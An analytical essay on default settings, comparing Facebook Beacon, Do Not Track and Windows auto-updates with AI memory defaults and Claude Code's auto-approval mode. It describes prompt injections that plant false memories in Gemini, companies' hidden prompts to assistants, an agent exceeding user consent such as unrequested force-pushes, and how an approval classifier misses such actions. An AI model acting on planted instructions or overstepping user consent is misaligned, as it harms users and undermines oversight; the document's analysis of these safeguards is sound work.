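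## What Facebook Beacon, Do Not Track and automatic updates teach

Software companies were setting and changing defaults long before AI assistants existed, and the outcomes of some of those cases are now known. Facebook's Beacon published members' purchases unless they objected within seconds. Microsoft set its browser to send Do Not Track requests to websites on behalf of users who had never stated a preference. Microsoft and Google also began installing security updates without waiting for users to act, which worked well until Microsoft used the same channel to push a new operating system.

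### Facebook Beacon

Facebook launched Beacon on 6 November 2007 with 44 partner websites. Each partner added a few lines of code to its site (Boulton, 2007, *Facebook Refreshes Ad System After Privacy Protest*). When a Facebook member rented a film or booked a trip on one of these sites, the partner reported it to Facebook, which told the member's friends.

Facebook (2007) said in its launch announcement that members would see a prompt asking whether they wanted to share the activity, but in practice it shared the activity unless they refused. In *Marek v. Lane*, a statement on the later lawsuit, US Chief Justice Roberts (2013) explains that to refuse, a member had to click an icon in a pop-up window that appeared for about ten seconds. In other accounts, the window stayed up for 20 or 30 seconds, perhaps because Facebook extended the time after people complained. Members who had switched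 to another window or picked up the phone could miss it even at 30 seconds.

Many members learned how Beacon worked only when it shared their activity with their friends. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld wrote in his dissent in *Lane v. Facebook* (Hug, 2012), a federal appeals court decision, that opting out "required video game skills." He recounts Sean Lane's complaint that Facebook told more than 700 friends about a ring Lane had bought as a surprise for his wife. Some partners had also misunderstood Beacon. Malik reports in *Hey Coke, Don't Just Blame Facebook* that a Coca-Cola marketing executive had thought it was opt-in.

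The campaign group MoveOn.org started a petition on 20 November, and more than 50,000 people signed it in nine days. Facebook at first replied that users would soon get used to Beacon, as the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook adds safeguards on purchase data* (2007) reported. It had some reason to think so, because a year earlier it had kept the News Feed, the stream of updates about friends, after more than 700,000 people protested against it. The Beacon petition drew one-fourteenth as many people, about 0.1 percent of Facebook's 55 million users.

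The number of complaints was therefore a poor guide to whether people would adapt. The subject of the complaints might have been a better one. The News Feed rearranged things people had already put on Facebook, whereas Beacon published things they had done elsewhere and never posted.

On 29 November, Facebook made Beacon opt-in. According to Boulton, members now had to click "OK" before Facebook published the first story from each partner site. If they ignored the notice, it went away and Facebook published nothing. A week later, Facebook added a switch that turned Beacon off completely. In Facebook's *Announcement* (2007), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg apologised and said the flaw in the opt-out design was that Beacon still shared a story when someone forgot to decline.

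The new default limited what Facebook published, but partner sites could still send it data. The security researcher Stefan Berteau tested this by saving three recipes on Epicurious, a partner site. He clicked "No thanks" for the first two and was logged out of Facebook for the third. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that the site sent Facebook details of all three actions along with Berteau's account name. Facebook said it deleted the data when someone declined, but users had no way to check. An AI company could make the same partial correction to a memory feature by stopping its assistant from mentioning old conversations while still storing them.

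Nineteen people sued Facebook over Beacon in August 2008, and in September 2009 the company agreed to shut it down and pay $9.5 million. About $3 million covered legal costs and payments to the named plaintiffs, and the rest funded a new online privacy foundation. The other people covered by the settlement received no money.

The settlement was itself opt-out. Facebook notified 3,663,651 people, who lost the right to sue over Beacon unless they excluded themselves, and 108 did. The trial court approved the deal partly because so few people objected or excluded themselves, and Hug upheld it. But few people would be expected to respond to an emailed legal notice, whatever they thought of the terms. Roberts pointed out that Facebook could have relaunched the same program under another name, although US regulators have since imposed orders on companies that changed users' privacy settings.

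### Do Not Track and its successor

Do Not Track was only a message that browsers sent to websites. A browser with the setting on added "DNT: 1" to each request, which meant the user preferred not to be tracked. "DNT: 0" meant the user allowed tracking, and no message meant the user had expressed no preference. The browser did nothing to stop a website from ignoring the message and tracking the user.

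The signal therefore depended on website operators believing it. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final text of the proposed standard, requires the signal to reflect a deliberate choice by the user, so a general-purpose browser must leave it unset by default. The text makes an exception for a browser that people choose for its privacy, such as the imaginary "UltraPrivacyFred", because choosing that browser already implies a preference.

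By autumn 2012, Firefox, Safari, Opera and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome, all supported Do Not Track but left users to turn it on. *Do Not Track Does Not Conquer* (Willis, 2012) describes Mozilla's reasoning that a preset signal would express the browser maker's choice. Critics argued that no sensible person wanted to be tracked.

Microsoft sided with the critics and announced in May 2012 that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Lynch (2012), Microsoft's chief privacy officer, explained that people setting up Windows 8 would choose between "Express Settings," with a prominent notice that this turned Do Not Track on, and "Customize," where they could turn it off. This notice was far better than Beacon's because it had no countdown and came before anything happened. According to MediaPost's *Can Apache's Do-Not-Track Killer Survive?*, many observers thought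 this approach complied with the draft standard. But someone who clicks "Express Settings" may only want to finish setting up the computer.

Roy Fielding, an editor of the Do Not Track standard, also co-founded Apache, whose server software ran about 60 percent of websites. In September 2012, he wrote a patch that made Apache discard the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10. "The only reason DNT exists is to express a non-default option," he said, as quoted in IAPP's *Web software to ignore DNT by default setting* (2012).

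A hypothetical example illustrates Fielding's worry. Suppose 10 of every 100 users would turn the signal on themselves, and 5 would turn it off if they found it on. Under opt-in, a website receives 10 signals, all from people who chose to send them. Under default-on, it receives 95, and its operator cannot tell which 10 come from people who would have chosen to send them. Fielding's patch would have discarded all 95. As a result, Internet Explorer users who cared about tracking ended up with a weaker signal than Firefox users who cared just as much.

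The following month, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade groups with more than 5,000 member companies, said that its members need not honour a Do Not Track signal that was on by default. According to Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track*, the groups that enforced the alliance's rules would not penalise anyone for ignoring such a signal. The Independent's *Microsoft turns off 'Do Not Track' as default Internet Explorer setting* reported that advertisers had earlier agreed to respect Do Not Track as long as it was not a default, but that few did so afterwards.

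Microsoft's default was not the only reason Do Not Track failed, because advertisers also resisted signals that users had deliberately chosen to send. Willis reports that two industry groups planned to keep collecting data about people who sent the signal and only stop showing them targeted advertisements. A third asked for an exception for marketing, which would have covered most of what the signal was meant to prevent. Microsoft's default gave these companies a respectable reason to ignore the signal, which some of them probably wanted to do anyway.

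A user who leaves a setting unchanged has not shown a wish either to avoid tracking or to be tracked. The advertisers correctly made the first point about the browser's default, but they ignored the second and kept tracking people who had sent no signal.

Microsoft (2015) announced in April that it would stop turning on the Do Not Track signal by default, because websites could otherwise argue that it did not reflect users' preferences. The working group closed in January 2019. Fielding and Singer record that too few companies had adopted the standard to justify continuing.

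Do Not Track's successor, Global Privacy Control, appeared in 2020. It is a similar signal, but it is a request not to sell or share the user's personal information, and California law requires businesses to comply. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal.

Browser makers, however, had no duty to offer the signal. California changed that in October 2025 with the Opt Me Out Act, as the law firm BCLP explains in *How the California Opt Me Out Act (AB 566) Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025). From 1 January 2027, every browser must include an easy-to-find setting for sending it. Until then, people whose browser lacks the setting can install an extension, as the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, advises in *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026).

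The California Legislature's *AB 566* does not require the setting to be on by default. It defines the signal as one that communicates "the consumer's choice," much as the Do Not Track standard did. Brave, a browser that people choose largely for its privacy features, sends Global Privacy Control by default, which makes it a real example of the "UltraPrivacyFred" exception.

### Automatic updates and the Windows 10 upgrade

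With software updates, doing nothing can be the dangerous option. In July 2003, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Almost four weeks later, a self-copying program called Blaster began spreading through that flaw. It infected computers whose owners had not installed the patch, then used them to attack others.

Windows XP Service Pack 2, a large free update released in August 2004, was partly a response to attacks of this kind. It turned on the Windows firewall by default and added a setup screen that strongly recommended automatic updates but let the user decline for the time being. Some businesses objected to receiving the pack automatically because it could stop their existing programs from working. Microsoft gave them a tool that blocked its automatic delivery, first for 120 days and then for 240.

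Google went further in 2008 with Chrome, which checked for updates every few hours, downloaded them in the background and applied them the next time it started, all without asking. Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich measured the effect in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009). They counted browser versions in the anonymised logs of Google's web servers, since browsers normally report their version when they request a page.

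Three weeks after a new release, 97 percent of Chrome users had the latest version, compared with 85 percent of Firefox users, 53 percent of Safari users and 24 percent of Opera users. Firefox prompted users before installing an update, while Opera users had to download and reinstall the whole browser.

People had chosen their own browsers, so this was not an experiment. Chrome was only months old and probably attracted people who liked new software. But Opera also appealed to enthusiasts, so a difference in users is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap. Duebendorfer and Frei left out Internet Explorer, then the most popular browser, because it did not report its minor version. Their figures are good evidence that silent updating installs patches quickly, but do not measure how many attacks the patches prevented or how many programs the patches broke.

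Companies can also use a trusted update channel to promote and deliver a new product, as Microsoft did with Windows 10. Microsoft made the upgrade free to most people with Windows 7 or 8.1 for a year from July 2015, and used Windows' update system to install a program advertising the offer. In early 2016, it reclassified the upgrade as a "recommended" update, a category that many computers downloaded automatically. Users could still refuse before the installation finished.

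That spring, Microsoft changed the notice to give a date for the upgrade. To cancel, the user had to find a link in the text. Clicking the red X in the corner closed the window but left the upgrade scheduled, and on its support page Microsoft treated the X as equivalent to "OK." The BBC reported complaints that this was a trick, since people had long used the X to dismiss an offer. Beacon's designers had made much the same choice when they counted a vanished pop-up as consent.

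At the end of June 2016, a month before the free Windows 10 upgrade offer ended, Microsoft announced a clearer notice with a button for declining. Clicking the X would no longer count as agreement. The Seattle Times reported that Teri Goldstein, a Californian travel agent, had won $10,000 from Microsoft after saying that an unwanted upgrade had left her work computer barely usable. People could return to their old version of Windows within a month of upgrading, but they could not recover any working days they had lost.

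Many users probably benefited, because Windows 10 was more secure than what they had. Microsoft also had its own reasons, since it had publicly set a goal of having Windows 10 on a billion devices within a few years. The upgrade also threatened the trust that automatic updates depended on. Anyone who turned updates off to avoid Windows 10 also stopped receiving security patches automatically.

### How the cases compare with AI features

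| | Who bore the harm | Could it be undone? | Whom the default served | Did others have to honour it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon | Members and people close to them | No, once friends had seen the story | Mainly Facebook and its partners | No |
| Do Not Track in Internet Explorer 10 | Users who really wanted the signal | The setting could, but the lost credibility was harder to restore | Users, if websites complied | Yes, and few did |
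| Automatic security updates | Users whose programs an update broke | Usually, with another update | Users, the company, and people whom infected computers would have attacked | No |
| Windows 10 upgrade | Users whose computers or programs stopped working | Partly, within a month | Microsoft and some users | No |

An AI feature is most like Beacon when it affects other people, as an agent does when it sends emails, because restoring the old default can't undo those effects. Facebook reversed Beacon's default in just over three weeks, which is fast for a large company, but Beacon had already spoiled Lane's surprise.

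Beacon differs from an AI assistant's memory in how quickly people notice a problem. Beacon's mistakes appeared in front of the user's friends, who could mention them the same day. Overstock, a retail partner, left after about two weeks and some three dozen complaints, according to eWeek's *Facebook Lets Users Turn Off Beacon*. An assistant's mistaken memory can go unnoticed for months, so a first month with few complaints is much weaker evidence for a memory default than it would have been for Beacon.

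Automatic updates are the best precedent for switching on an AI feature without asking. The case for auto-approval is similar, since people with approval fatigue may be safer if the software stops asking. But a security patch is the same code on millions of computers, so the company can test it in advance, and if it fails, many users will see the same fault, which one correction can fix. An agent decides what to do afresh in each person's files, so a thousand successful sessions are weaker evidence that the next one will succeed.

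Refusing an update can also harm other people, because an unpatched computer can be used to attack strangers. That gives the company a reason to update it even when the owner does nothing. A developer who keeps permission prompts on mostly loses their own time. Automatic updates are therefore a better precedent for a default-on check that blocks dangerous commands than for a default that lets an agent run commands without asking.

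The Windows 10 episode applies more directly, because AI features often arrive through the same updates as security fixes. A user who stops updating an app to avoid a new agent will miss the fixes too. Microsoft faced a related backlash in 2024 over Recall, a Windows feature that saves snapshots of the screen, and made it opt-in before release. Companies can reduce the risk that users miss security fixes by delivering them separately from changes in what the AI may do.

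Do Not Track has the least in common with memory and auto-approval, which work inside the company's own product and don't need anyone else's cooperation. It is more relevant to an agent that shops or makes bookings on other companies' websites. If an approval might come from a default setting, a shop may reasonably doubt that the customer agreed to the purchase. The shop could then demand extra confirmation for every order an agent places, including those the customer had approved.

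## Judging a default for memory

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. To give an assistant memory, the company's software stores text about the user and adds it to the prompt, which is everything the model reads before it answers. Companies produce that text in several ways, and some of these methods make it much harder for the user to see or undo what the assistant has learned.

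### How assistants remember

ChatGPT's memory began as short notes that the software saved and inserted into later conversations. In an example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card. Users can read the notes and delete any of them, but deleting a conversation doesn't delete the notes saved from it.

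In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT that summarizes the user's past conversations. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes using a specially worded prompt to make ChatGPT print this summary. It included Willison's home town and fondness for pelicans, and classed 25 percent of Willison's recent messages as good interactions and 7 percent as bad. Willison could browse and delete ChatGPT's older notes but had no such control over the summary, which the software inserted into every new chat.

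OpenAI has since added a page that shows the highlights. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the page may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to raise a subject but does not delete the chat, file or email it came from. If a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from the old chats.

Claude can search past chats when the user asks about one, and the search appears on screen as a separate step, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. This search doesn't need a profile of the user. Claude also has a memory, now made up of short topic files that it writes during conversations.

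| Method | What the company keeps | What the user can see | How to remove something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved notes (ChatGPT) | Notes, stored apart from the chats | Every note | Delete the note and the chat it came from |
| Summary of past chats (ChatGPT) | A summary that the software keeps rewriting | Highlights, and sources under some answers | Delete it from the summary and from every chat, file or connected app that contains it |
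| Topic files (Claude) | Short files, stored apart from the chats | Every file | Edit or delete the file |
| Search (Claude) | Only the chats | Each search as it happens | Delete the chat |

### How the defaults changed

All three companies widened memory in steps. Cowork, in the last row of the table, is Anthropic's agent for everyday computer tasks.

| Product | Date | Step | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
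| ChatGPT | February 2024 | Saved notes, tested on a small group that OpenAI selected | On for that group |
| | September 2024 | Saved notes for free and business users, after paying subscribers in April | On in most countries |
| | April 2025 | Use of all past chats, for paying subscribers outside Europe | On if memory was already on |
| | May 2025 | The same for paying subscribers in Europe | Off |
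| | June 2025 | A lighter version for free users | On if memory was already on; a prompt in Europe |
| | June 2026 | Automatic memory that largely replaces saved notes | On, with a notice and a way back |
| Gemini | February 2025 | Recall of past chats for subscribers | Only on request |
| | August 2025 | Personal Context, which learns from past chats | On |
| | January 2026 | Personal Intelligence, which connects Gmail, Photos and other apps | Off |
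| Claude | 2025 | Recall of past chats | Only on request |
| | October 2025 | Automatic memory for Pro and Max subscribers | Off |
| | March 2026 | Automatic memory for free users | Probably on |
| | 25 August 2026 | One memory for chat and Cowork | On for Free, Pro and Max; off for Team and Enterprise |

Accounts of two of these defaults conflict. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gets Better at Remembering Info About You With Memory Improvements* (2025) called ChatGPT's saved notes opt-in, while BGR and Popular Science reported that they were on by default, though BGR said the EU was an exception. OpenAI's 2024 announcement fits the second version better, because it told users that ChatGPT could pick up details by itself and explained how to turn memory off.

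MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* described Claude's memory as an opt-in feature in October 2025. Glennon's guide for Syracuse University, *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It*, reports that memory reached free users in March 2026 with its settings already on. Anthropic's own pages confirm the default for August 2026 but not for March. The default therefore changed between October 2025 and August 2026. March is the most likely date, since Glennon directs readers to the settings page that Claude used before the August version.

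Free ChatGPT users got the fuller kind of memory later than subscribers because OpenAI first had to cut the computing power needed to serve them to about a fifth, according to its *Dreaming*. The delay was not for safety testing, so a wider release can simply mean that a feature now takes less computing power to run.

Google's change in August 2025 caused a different confusion, between memory and training. Before it, subscribers had to ask Gemini to recall a chat, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025). Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced that Gemini would learn from past chats by default, and that Google would use a sample of people's uploads to improve its services, under a separate setting. PPC Land quotes a privacy advocate who confused the two settings, warning that Personal Context,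 the past-chats setting, let Gemini train on people's chats. Someone who acted on that warning could have turned off the wrong one. In 2026, Google extended the past-chats setting to all users in Canada, again on by default, according to its *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*.

### Carrying an old choice over to a new feature

When ChatGPT began to use all past chats, OpenAI relied on people's existing memory setting. Outside Europe, accounts with memory on got the wider version automatically. People who had turned memory off did not get it, as The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reported.

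OpenAI was right to leave the second group alone, because those users had deliberately turned memory off. If saved notes were on by default, many people in the first group had left them on without ever opening the settings, so they had given no earlier consent for OpenAI to carry over.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for not asking again when people had knowingly accepted saved notes. Someone who wants an assistant to remember that they have a toddler may well want it to remember other things, and would find a second question tedious. Chat history had its own off switch, and ChatGPT displayed a notice at startup. But these users had accepted a list they could read line by line, while the new version drew on remarks they had made in passing, including in chats from before it existed. A person who asked about divorce law in 2024 had no reason to expect the subject to influence answers a year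 later.

A company should ask users again when a new feature uses their information in a way they could not have expected when they first chose. By that standard, OpenAI should have asked everyone about chat history. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, it did ask in Europe, where paying subscribers had to enable the feature in their settings and free users saw a prompt. OpenAI could also have started with new chats and left out old ones until the user added them. Anthropic does something similar with sensitive topics, which Claude saves only from the moment the user allows it.

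Several small extensions can add up to a large one. Someone who left saved notes on in September 2024 and never made a choice about memory could, two years later, have an assistant that wrote its own summary of their chats and drew on their uploaded files. For the June 2026 version, OpenAI did at least notify users and let them return to saved notes.

In September 2026, OpenAI also made new connections to ChatGPT's Health feature follow the user's permission setting for plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services. If users have never changed that setting, ChatGPT uses their health data when relevant without asking each time, though it still asks before a sensitive action such as emailing the data to someone. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen to allow this. Because those users made a choice, the figure is better evidence of what users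 want than a low opt-out rate would be. But up to 30 percent had not chosen to allow it, and new users who feel the same way now have to find the setting and change it.

Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes an opt-in, separate from the past-chats setting, where users choose which apps to connect. Google did not treat the past-chats setting as permission to read a user's email.

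An upgrade can also make a protective habit stop working. In Claude's older memory, deleting a conversation also removed it from what Claude remembered. In the current version, the topic files remain after the conversation is deleted. Glennon recommends deleting conversations to clear them from memory, so a reader who followed the guide today would leave the memory in place. Glennon also suggests opening Claude in a private browser window, but Claude still saves the chats of anyone who logs in that way. The user needs Claude's own incognito chat. Since a university's AI specialist confused private browsing with incognito chat, many other users will too.

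### Evidence of harm

Memory can bring up a fact where it doesn't belong. When Willison asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume, the picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, Willison's home town. Willison removed it with one more message. Memory caused more trouble when Willison tested whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken. Memory had already supplied the town from earlier chats, so Willison had to rerun the whole test.

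*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured such leaks with invented users, each with more than 100 personal details in memory. Each task made some details necessary and others inappropriate, much as a diagnosis belongs in a letter to a doctor but not in one to a landlord. Models leaked up to 69 percent of the details they should have withheld, and those that leaked less were often less useful. GPT-5's leak rate rose from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after 40. Real users' memories probably contain fewer secrets, so these rates may be too high for ordinary use. The increase over repeated tasks matters more for judging a default, because a short preview would miss most of it.

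Memory can also make an assistant too agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without them. Memory profiles, which condense a person's conversations into a description, were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including a 45 percent increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample is small, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study. Still, a company that judges memory by user ratings could miss this problem, since people tend to like being agreed with.

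An attacker can use prompt injection to plant a false memory, which then affects later conversations. In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger hid instructions in a document and asked Gemini to summarise it. After the user gave an ordinary reply such as "yes", Gemini saved the claim that the user was 102 years old. This demonstration shows that the attack was possible but doesn't measure how often it would work.

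Companies have tried the same trick for marketing. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, Microsoft's security researchers (2026) found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that told AI assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. Microsoft counted attempts, so it is unknown how many assistants followed the prompts.

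OpenAI's published tests of memory mostly measure its benefits. They check whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows preferences and notices that time has passed, for example by no longer recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user has flown home. Except for requests not to mention something, they don't test whether ChatGPT brings up a correct, current fact where it is out of place. Google admits that Gemini can have this fault. It might see hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course and conclude that they love golf, when they only go to watch their son.

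### How the protections differ

By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users can allow these topics, for instance so that Claude considers a gluten allergy when suggesting recipes, but Claude never saves criminal history or immigration status. Google's rule applies later, when Gemini answers. Gemini aims not to make unprompted assumptions about the user's health but will discuss it if asked. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless asked, and it now warns on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

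Keeping information out of memory is the stronger protection if the software recognises what is sensitive. A question about a medicine's side effects may be easy to classify, but a series of questions about sleeping badly is harder. Once a user allows sensitive topics, Claude displays a notice each time it saves one. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports an objection from the journalist David Gewirtz that such notices might not reassure someone who is struggling and wants help.

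All three products offer a chat that stays out of memory. Google keeps these chats for up to 72 hours, and OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety. These chats help only people who know in advance that a conversation will be private. Claude used to summarise a conversation after it ended, which left time to decide whether it was worth keeping, but it now saves details as the user types. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat can draw on existing memories if the user selects the personalised version. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users cannot change this choice once the chat has started.

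European users have had more protective defaults because consent law there is stricter. OpenAI left out Europe and South Korea when it released saved notes to subscribers in 2024, according to Windows Report's *ChatGPT Plus subscribers get access to Memory*, and Google launched Personal Context outside the EU, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI later made its chat-history feature opt-in in Europe and default-on elsewhere. OpenAI could roughly estimate how much of the feature's use elsewhere is due to the default by comparing the share of Europeans who turned it on with the share of other users who left it on.

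Anthropic has made the default stricter for organisations. The older memory was on by default for Enterprise customers. Now an owner has to turn memory on for the organisation, and each employee then has to turn it on too. Anthropic presumably expects companies to worry about what an assistant stores about their work, but a free user may type in equally private things.

### Questions to ask about a memory default

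- How many people with memory on turned it on themselves? If the company can't tell, it should treat "on" as no answer and ask before it widens the feature.
- Does the change reach back to old conversations? If so, users need a chance to exclude them before the software reads them, because deleting the result afterwards may take several steps.
- Can an ordinary user find the cause of a strange answer and remove it for good? A company can test this by planting a wrong fact in trial accounts, asking people to get rid of it, and checking a week later whether it has come back.
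- How do answers with memory compare with answers to the same questions without it? The comparison should count misplaced facts and undue agreement as well as successful recall.
- Has the company followed the same accounts for long enough that memories have built up and gone out of date?
- What can the assistant do with what it remembers? A planted preference for one supplier produces bad advice in a chat. In an agent such as Cowork, it could end up in a finished budget that nobody checks.

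## Judging a default for automatic approval of actions

A wrongly approved command takes effect at once, unlike a wrong memory. A company that turns on auto-approval by default is betting that its automated check will stop more harmful commands than its users would have. Anthropic has published an unusual amount of evidence on whether this is true of Claude Code's auto mode, including how often the check fails.

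### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, each action Claude Code proposes goes through a fixed sequence of checks, which Anthropic describes in its documentation.

The software first checks for a permission rule written by the developer or an administrator. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for the project's test command, lets the action run. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one that permits every Python command, because an agent can do almost anything with Python. If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit most of those in the project folder without further review. Nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier.

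The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't argue for an exception, and an attacker's hidden text can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier sometimes lacks context. If Claude tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name Claude looked up from one it made up. A separate check scans incoming content for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

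When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a developer who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

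Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks uploads to the shared code. But the limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation and drops that message, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

The classifier's first stage is a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, and its second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the classifier's results on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted.

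| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

At the first stage's false-alarm rate, a session would reach twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 when both stages are used. Anthropic accepted roughly ten more misses per hundred overeager actions to reduce false alarms this much, so the setting that became the default already trades some caution for convenience. Because there were only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

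In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Under Anthropic's current, stricter rules, even "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch.

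Auto mode changes who approves Claude's actions, and it also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Claude still asks when the user's request depends on an answer. Making auto mode the default therefore also changes how often Claude checks what the user meant.

### From preview to default in under five months

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team plans. An administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* then recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can't affect anything important.

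In early June, Anthropic extended automatic approval of actions to people who use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but they had to set a special variable to enable it (Anthropic, 2026). A release on 10 July removed that step, as Ishikawa (2026) describes in *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207*. Automatic approval became the default for subscribers on 14 August, which Hall (2026) reported the same day in *PSA*.

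| Date in 2026 | Who was affected | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Team plans | Off |
| Early June | Customers of the three cloud services | Off |
| 14 August | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | On |
| 25 September | Interactive sessions through outside providers, or with usage reporting turned off | On |
| 28 September | Interactive sessions on every plan and provider | On |
| Late October | Most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | On |

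According to Anthropic's changelog, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode for Enterprise and API users, unless someone has configured another mode. One exception is organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their sessions still start in Manual mode. Anthropic said in October that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing the default in the other Claude apps.

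On 29 September, Anthropic also made some unattended runs, such as scripts and scheduled jobs with nobody present to see a notice or answer a prompt, start in auto mode. It later reversed the change, so these runs now start in Manual mode, where an action that needs approval fails unless someone has allowed it in advance.

The new default can also add to a customer's bill. In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's computing and said it planned to do the same for Enterprise and API customers. According to its documentation, separate classifier requests still count towards those customers' usage, though some sessions now get the check without a separate request.

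Auto mode's rules have also changed since people first tried it. In March, Anthropic listed pushing directly to a project's main branch among the actions the classifier blocked. The current documentation allows pushes to any branch of the project the agent is working in, including the main one, with some exceptions for branches that publish the code. Anthropic has tightened other rules, for instance by blocking attempts to collect the login credentials of the machine the agent runs on. People who chose auto mode after reading the March rules have therefore since been given different ones, and the summer's test results apply to the rules in force at that time.

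The notice that Claude Code displays about the new default may not be enough. On 23 November, eight weeks after the default last changed, the software blogger Ganglani (2026) wrote in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that almost nobody had noticed the change, though this is one person's impression. Ganglani also told readers that the default had quietly made their team less safe. Whether that is true depends on how much protection the old prompts gave.

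### How people used the old prompts

In its August announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

The 97 percent approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself. If 5 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent. Anthropic also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rejected plans show that people read plans, but they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so a user can reasonably reject two plans in five and still approve nearly every command.

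Settings data show that the prompts had already stopped working as a safeguard for many users. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and many of those rules let the agent run any Python or Node.js program. About 62 percent had either used bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

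The effect of the new default depends on which of these people it moves. Those who start every session in bypassPermissions have the most to gain from auto mode, but they keep their setting unless they agree to switch. Developers in Manual mode who have allowed every Python command are moved to auto mode, and they may end up with more protection because auto mode suspends that rule. The default also moves developers who kept Manual mode because they read every prompt. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

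Anthropic built auto mode, first released as a preview, mainly for people who were skipping permission checks altogether, and then made it the default for people who weren't. To justify the change, Anthropic needed to show that the classifier does better than ordinary users answering prompts.

### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

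The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0 percent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

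Requiring approval from both the developer and the classifier before a command runs would have stopped 943 commands. That is a catch rate of 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone, and the developer would still face every prompt. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently hard for people to catch too.

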